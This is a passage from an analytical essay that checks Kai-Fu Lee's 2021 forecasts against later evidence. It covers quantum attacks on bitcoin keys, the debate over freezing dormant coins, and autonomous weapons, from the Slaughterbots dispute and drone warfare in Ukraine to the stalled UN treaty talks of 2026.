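*Quantum Horizon* puts the largest machines of mid-2026 at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the best demonstrations at up to 96 logical qubits. Google's design needs more than 400 times as many physical qubits as anyone has put in one computer. The gap looks much smaller for machines that use atoms as qubits. Physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, about half the number Cain and colleagues' balanced design needs, but they haven't computed with that array, and fault-tolerant processing has reached only about 500 atoms. The design also assumes a round of error correction every millisecond, while a recent experiment took several milliseconds per round. Even at the assumed speed, the machine would have to run for most of a year to find one key.

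IBM plans to finish a machine called Starling by 2029. Nelson (2025), in *IBM’s New Quantum Roadmap Brings the Bitcoin Threat Closer*, reports that it should perform 100 million operations on 200 error-corrected, or logical, qubits. Breaking a bitcoin key would take roughly that many operations but about six times as many logical qubits. PostQuantum's *Predicting 2031* infers that a code-breaking machine could follow in the early 2030s. Alice & Bob, which like IBM has a commercial interest in optimistic forecasts, told Fortune (2025) that it could cut the number of physical qubits per logical qubit from 1,000 to as few as 20 in about five years.

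A talk at PQCrypto (2025), a conference on quantum-resistant cryptography, was far more cautious. The speaker noted that Google had gone from 72 qubits in 2022 to 105 in 2024. At that pace, quantum computers would break 2,048-bit RSA in 2088, or in 2052 if the number of qubits doubled every eighteen months. These dates depend heavily on the size of the machine required. Reaching the half million qubits that Babbush and colleagues say are needed would take about twelve doublings from 105, which moves the earlier date to around 2042 and the later one to about 2070.

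Extrapolations like these are crude, and Babbush and colleagues think counting qubits is a poor way to measure progress. They expect progress to come in jumps, as engineers solve one scaling problem after another. Still, the recalculation shows how much has changed since 2021. According to Pirate Wires, experts used to think breaking bitcoin would take millions of qubits, more than anybody could realistically build before 2040. Lee's 80 percent is still high, but it looks less rash than it did, mainly because theorists have greatly reduced the number of qubits needed.

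### Were resistant codes too expensive?

Lee wrote that quantum-resistant algorithms existed but took so much computing that most companies and bitcoin organizations weren't considering them. That was too pessimistic even in 2021, because NIST, the US standards agency, had been running a public competition to choose such algorithms since 2016. It published its first three standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on secret keys and two for digital signatures. Babbush and colleagues report that post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers, already protects internet traffic. A few small blockchains, such as the Quantum Resistant Ledger, use it exclusively, and larger ones such as Solana and Algorand have tried it.

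For bitcoin, the main problem with post-quantum signatures is their size. A signature of the kind Taproot introduced takes up 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes up 2,420. Every full bitcoin node has to download and check every signature, so a nearly fortyfold increase would mean either fewer payments or much more data. Earlier proposals that would have used more bandwidth caused disputes that split the currency in two.

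Governments can set deadlines for their own systems. A NIST draft would deprecate vulnerable cryptography after 2030 and disallow it after 2035. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough quantum computer by 2030, but he supports these dates because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." Bitcoin has no authority that could impose such a deadline. The Human Rights Foundation, which wants dissidents to be able to rely on bitcoin, expects replacing its vulnerable cryptography to take years of research and coordination in an "ideologically divided ecosystem".

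### Whether to freeze old coins

One draft proposal, BIP-360, would add an address type that keeps Taproot's more flexible features without exposing the public key. This would protect coins that are not being spent, but payments in progress would remain vulnerable until bitcoin also adopted post-quantum signatures.

The dispute is about coins whose owners never move them. A new address type can't protect these coins, because somebody has to sign the transfer with the old key. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million vulnerable coins are dormant. Under another proposal, BIP-361, owners could at first still move coins out of old addresses, and two years later the network would freeze whatever was left. In *Quantum Revision*, Birch describes a final stage, not yet worked out, in which owners could recover frozen coins by proving ownership in some other way. He is also curious to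 see whether Satoshi's coins would move, since that would show that their owner is still around.

Supporters of a freeze say that without one, the coins will go to whoever builds the machine first. Some opponents reply that the market would recover quickly from a single theft. Lopp disputes this in *Quantum Attack Game Theory*, and he seems to be right, because a thief would have to break thousands of keys one by one. The thief might sell coins for months or years, and buyers wouldn't know how many were still to come.

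The main objection to a freeze is that it violates a principle many bitcoin users believe in, "your keys, your coins", which holds that whoever has the key should always be able to spend the coins. This principle loses much of its appeal once a thief can calculate the key. But a freeze would also take coins from people who are in prison or missed the news, and it would do so on a fixed date even if quantum computers turned out to be decades away. It would also show that a majority can cancel someone's money, which is what bitcoin's inventor wanted to prevent. The case for a freeze therefore depends on how soon a quantum computer that can calculate keys is likely to arrive, and waiting until this is certain may delay the freeze too long.

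Babbush and colleagues suggest that governments could license the recovery of dormant coins, much as they regulate salvage from shipwrecks. They advise bitcoin's users to destroy the coins first. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made the same comparison in January 2025, when he asked in *Above my pay grade* when Satoshi's fortune would acquire the status of gold doubloons on the ocean floor.

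Lee's "inevitable" is therefore too strong, since a freeze could prevent the theft of dormant coins. But if a capable machine arrives before a freeze, it's hard to see what would stop a thief. Lee was also wrong that people would take the problem seriously only after a heist, although for bitcoin itself there are still only proposals. Babbush and colleagues think the first sign of a code-breaking quantum computer could be stolen coins on the blockchain. That warning would come very late, because bitcoin's users would need years to move to safer addresses and the thief would already be at work.

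## Autonomous weapons as a third revolution in warfare

The drones in "Quantum Genocide" require much less new technology than the quantum computer used to steal the bitcoin. In *The Third Revolution in Warfare* (2021), an article for The Atlantic adapted from *AI 2041*, Lee argues that autonomous weapons already exist and are the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. More than 100 AI experts had already used that phrase in a letter asking the UN to ban such weapons, as DW's *Technologies that revolutionized warfare* recounts.

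Lee says an experienced hobbyist could build an assassin drone for less than $1,000, and that a swarm of 10,000 that "could wipe out half a city" might cost as little as $10 million. Unlike a suicide bomber, the attacker doesn't have to die, and when a machine kills the wrong person it is unclear who is responsible. Because the weapons can recognize faces or ways of walking, they could hunt one person or every member of a group, so Lee fears genocide as well as assassination. Countries will feel compelled to build them because they expect their rivals to. Deterrence won't restrain them, since the victim of a surprise attack may not know who launched it. A fast exchange of attacks could also escalate to nuclear war. Lee concludes that no other use of AI so clearly "conflicts with our morals and threatens humanity".

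Lee grants that autonomous weapons could save soldiers' lives by fighting in their place. A responsible army could also use them to avoid hitting children, civilians and its own side, much as a car can brake for its driver, and they could defend people against assassins. But Lee thinks the dangers far outweigh these benefits. The two would also be hard to separate, because software that can tell a soldier from a child is close to being able to pick out members of a particular group.

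### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Lee defines full autonomy as a machine searching for a person, deciding to attack and killing them without human involvement. His example of a weapon already in use is the Harpy, an Israeli drone from the 1990s that flies to an area, hunts for specific targets and destroys them. The Harpy meets the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because it selects its own targets, but it hunts radar stations, not people.

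If the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon, such weapons existed decades before Lee wrote, and giving them an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2041 makes no sense. His forecast must therefore be about cheap weapons that recognize people and attack in large numbers.

Governments have also struggled to agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. At a UN meeting in 2015, some participants argued that existing systems were already autonomous, while the United Kingdom said that autonomous weapons "do not and may never" exist, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2015). In 2018 China proposed a definition so narrow that a weapon would qualify only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it had started. A government can easily support a ban on such weapons, since few military commanders would want them.

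### The $1,000 assassin

Lee illustrates the danger with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which bird-sized drones find particular people and kill them with a small explosive charge. He says this isn't merely fiction, because "one such drone nearly killed the president of Venezuela in 2018".

That example doesn't support Lee, because people were flying the drones by remote control. In August 2018, two commercial drones carrying explosives went off near a military parade in Caracas where Nicolás Maduro was speaking. Neither reached him, and Venezuela's government said its jamming equipment had thrown one off course. The attack is good evidence that cheap drones can endanger a head of state, but not that a drone could find him by itself.

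Lee appears to have priced the swarm by multiplying 10,000 drones by $1,000 each. The price per drone is reasonable, since the small attack drones that Ukraine and Russia use often cost only a few hundred dollars. But the attacker also has to find the targets, bring the drones within range and get them past defenses. When Ukraine raided Russian air bases in June 2025, it used 117 small drones, each with its own pilot, and smuggled them deep into Russia in trucks. By Ukraine's account, preparations took more than a year and a half, so the drones must have been one of the cheaper parts of the operation.

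Failures would also raise the cost. If four out of five drones malfunction or are stopped by defenses, an attacker needs 50,000 of them, at $50 million, to do what Lee expects from 10,000. Many modern fighter jets cost more than that, so a state could easily afford it. It would be much harder for a terrorist group, the kind of attacker Lee discusses first. "Half a city" is also an exaggeration. If each drone kills one person, as in the film, 10,000 drones could kill half the people in a town of 20,000.

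Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group behind the first US policy on autonomy in weapons, had criticized the film's reasoning four years before Lee's article. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), which IEEE Spectrum published in full, he granted that the film "works great" as propaganda but thought it failed miserably as an argument for a ban. He didn't deny that someone could build a small lethal drone, but he doubted the rest of the story, in which governments mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, nobody finds a defense, and terrorists get hold of thousands and coordinate an attack.

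The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who appears in the film, replied with three co-authors in 2018. They worried mainly about scale, because a person can fire only one rifle at a time but could launch thousands of weapons that need no pilot. They also thought a treaty could keep such weapons away from terrorists by preventing arms makers from mass-producing them.

In a final response in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) observed that two people who agree about what a technology can do may still expect very different futures from it. In an extract that CNAS (2018) published, he said the two sides disagreed as much about politics and how institutions behave as about engineering.

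The war in Ukraine has since tested some of these assumptions. Ukraine and Russia now make small attack drones by the million, which seems to support Russell's side on production, though the drones are for battlefield use and people pilot most of them. Both armies also jam drones and hang nets over roads. These defenses stop many drones, though far from all, so Scharre seems closer to right on that point. Terrorists are not yet known to have launched a swarm like the one in the film.

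Lee relies heavily on sources from one side of this debate. Besides the film, he quotes Russell's prediction that autonomous weapons will leave humans "utterly defenseless" and a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, which backed the film. The people behind these sources are serious, but they were campaigning together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

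### Who picks the targets in today's wars

Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, writes of the growing use of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. This is a loose use of the term, because drones usually have a remote pilot. In Ukraine, a person watching a video feed has steered most of the small attack drones.

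Jamming gives armies a strong reason to change this, because it can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. One response has been software that keeps the drone on course for its target after the link fails. Usually a person has already chosen the target, and the software only finishes the attack. Another response has been to keep the pilot in control by connecting the drone through a long optical fiber, which radio jamming can't affect.

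The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) states that countries already use weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few instances in conflict zones, but not yet widely. Their statement that use is still limited is fairly convincing, because they urgently want a treaty and would have reason to describe the weapons as common.

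Even the best-known case is uncertain. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator in 2020. The panel didn't establish that a drone had picked out and killed anyone by itself. Investigators can't easily tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person or a program triggered the attack, so there could be more such attacks than the public record suggests.

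Scharre noted in 2018 that several armed groups outside government control had launched mass drone attacks within a few weeks. In January of that year, 13 drones attacked Russian bases in Syria, and Russia said it had stopped them all. The drones reportedly flew to preset coordinates, which requires automatic navigation but not automatic target selection. The well-known attacks by such groups have used either drones of this kind or remotely piloted ones. That could change quickly, since software is much easier to copy and smuggle than a missile.

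### Deterrence and escalation

Nuclear deterrence depends on governments expecting that the victim of a nuclear attack will identify the attacker and destroy it in response. Lee argues that this logic fails for autonomous weapons because a first attack "may be untraceable", and may not even come from a country.

The drone and missile attack on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019 gives his worry some support. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. UN investigators later rejected the Houthis' claim. The dispute over responsibility lasted months, and Saudi Arabia never openly struck back. But it had wreckage to study and a strong suspicion from the start, so its restraint probably had more to do with politics than with doubt about who was responsible. The attack also didn't depend on weapons that chose their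 own targets. Autonomy can help an attacker hide because there may be no control signal to trace, but investigators can still examine wreckage, suppliers, launch sites and motives.

Lee's argument also depends on attacks that are both anonymous and very large, and these are the hardest to carry out. A single assassin drone might be very hard to trace, but one killing is less likely to start a nuclear war than an attack on a city. Someone who launches 10,000 drones has to buy or build them, store them and move them, which leaves thousands of pieces of evidence.

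His claims about anonymity and escalation are also hard to reconcile, because a country that doesn't know who attacked it has nobody to retaliate against. Both claims can hold only if its leaders guess who was responsible, and in a crisis they might well blame their usual enemy. This danger is real, but it comes from haste, and governments could reduce it by insisting on time to investigate before they respond.

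The last step, from drones to nuclear weapons, still requires a human decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all voted against the resolution, which is hardly reassuring, though it does not mean they plan to automate launches.

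Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that the pace of war could exceed what humans can manage, though this might take several decades. If he is right, Lee has identified a serious danger but may expect it too early. A Carnegie Council interview with Scharre also includes a caution against applying analogies of arms races and deterrence to these technologies. Lee denies that nuclear deterrence carries over to drones, but he still relies on the naval and nuclear arms races to predict a "race toward oblivion".

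### Keeping a human in the loop

The first of three remedies Lee considers is to have a person make every decision to kill. He objects that much of the value of autonomous weapons comes from the speed and precision gained by leaving people out, so no country that wants to win an arms race would accept the handicap. He adds that the rule would be hard to enforce and that its value depends on the character of the person making the decision.

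Keeping a human in the loop seems to be less of a handicap than Lee thought, at least for now. Drones with human pilots have transformed the war in Ukraine. But his doubts about how much this safeguard would achieve have held up well. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers using Lavender, a system that recommended people in Gaza as targets, often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. The Israeli military disputed this account, but if it is accurate, requiring human approval protected very few people.

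US policy has never required a person to approve each strike. The Pentagon's 2023 directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves commanders wide discretion. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, which resembles Lee's point that AI lacks the common sense to understand the consequences of an attack.

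### A ban, or rules, or neither

Lee's second remedy is a ban on autonomous weapons. He thinks earlier bans on blinding lasers and on chemical and biological weapons have worked, and he names the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia as the main opponents of a new one. His third remedy is regulation, which he expects to fail because it is hard to define an autonomous weapon and to check for violations.

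Diplomats have since moved toward a "two-tier approach," supported by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, in which a treaty would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. This eases the problem of definition, because a weapon that falls outside the ban can still face limits. It doesn't help much with inspection, because an army could turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one with a software update the day after an inspector found nothing wrong with it.

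Most governments want some kind of agreement on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, passed the first resolution on the subject in 2023, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Figures for the two later votes come from the United Nations.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States against |
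|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| General Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| General Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The important change is that the United States voted against the resolution in 2025. China abstained in both 2023 and 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes the 2025 resolution, which covers much of Lee's list of dangers, including an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to "non-State actors". But such resolutions aren't binding, and this one only encouraged further work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That treaty's 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

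The convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 was the best chance so far to start negotiating a treaty. Fifty states, including France, Germany and Brazil but not the United Kingdom, had called in October for a strict mandate to negotiate. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those resisting a timetable, and Washington largely preferred to let each country set its own controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian.

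Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in useful detail how the proposal was weakened from draft to draft, though his newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, a draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold blames both powers for weakening the text, though by his account Russia refused the last compromise.

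The conference ended just before five on Saturday morning, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). States now have until 2028 to agree by consensus on an instrument, which may not be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", which seems too favorable, though she admitted that it could be viewed pessimistically. ABC News quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complaining that states had agreed only to talk for a fourteenth year.

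Lee was right about two of the three main opponents, but his precedents were too encouraging. The ban on blinding lasers came out of this convention in 1995, when no major army depended on them. Drones are now central to how Russia fights, and the United States wants to develop autonomous ones without restrictions. Chemical weapons are a closer precedent because armies had used them on a huge scale, but their ban didn't prevent Syria's government from using them.

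Løvold expects supporters to seek a treaty in another forum, where no single country has a veto. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines in 1997, and the ban led many countries to destroy their stocks even though Russia, China and the United States stayed out. A similar treaty could discourage manufacturers and make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it wouldn't bind the countries most likely to build them. Members may also leave once they feel threatened, and by late 2025 several countries reportedly intended to withdraw from the landmine treaty.
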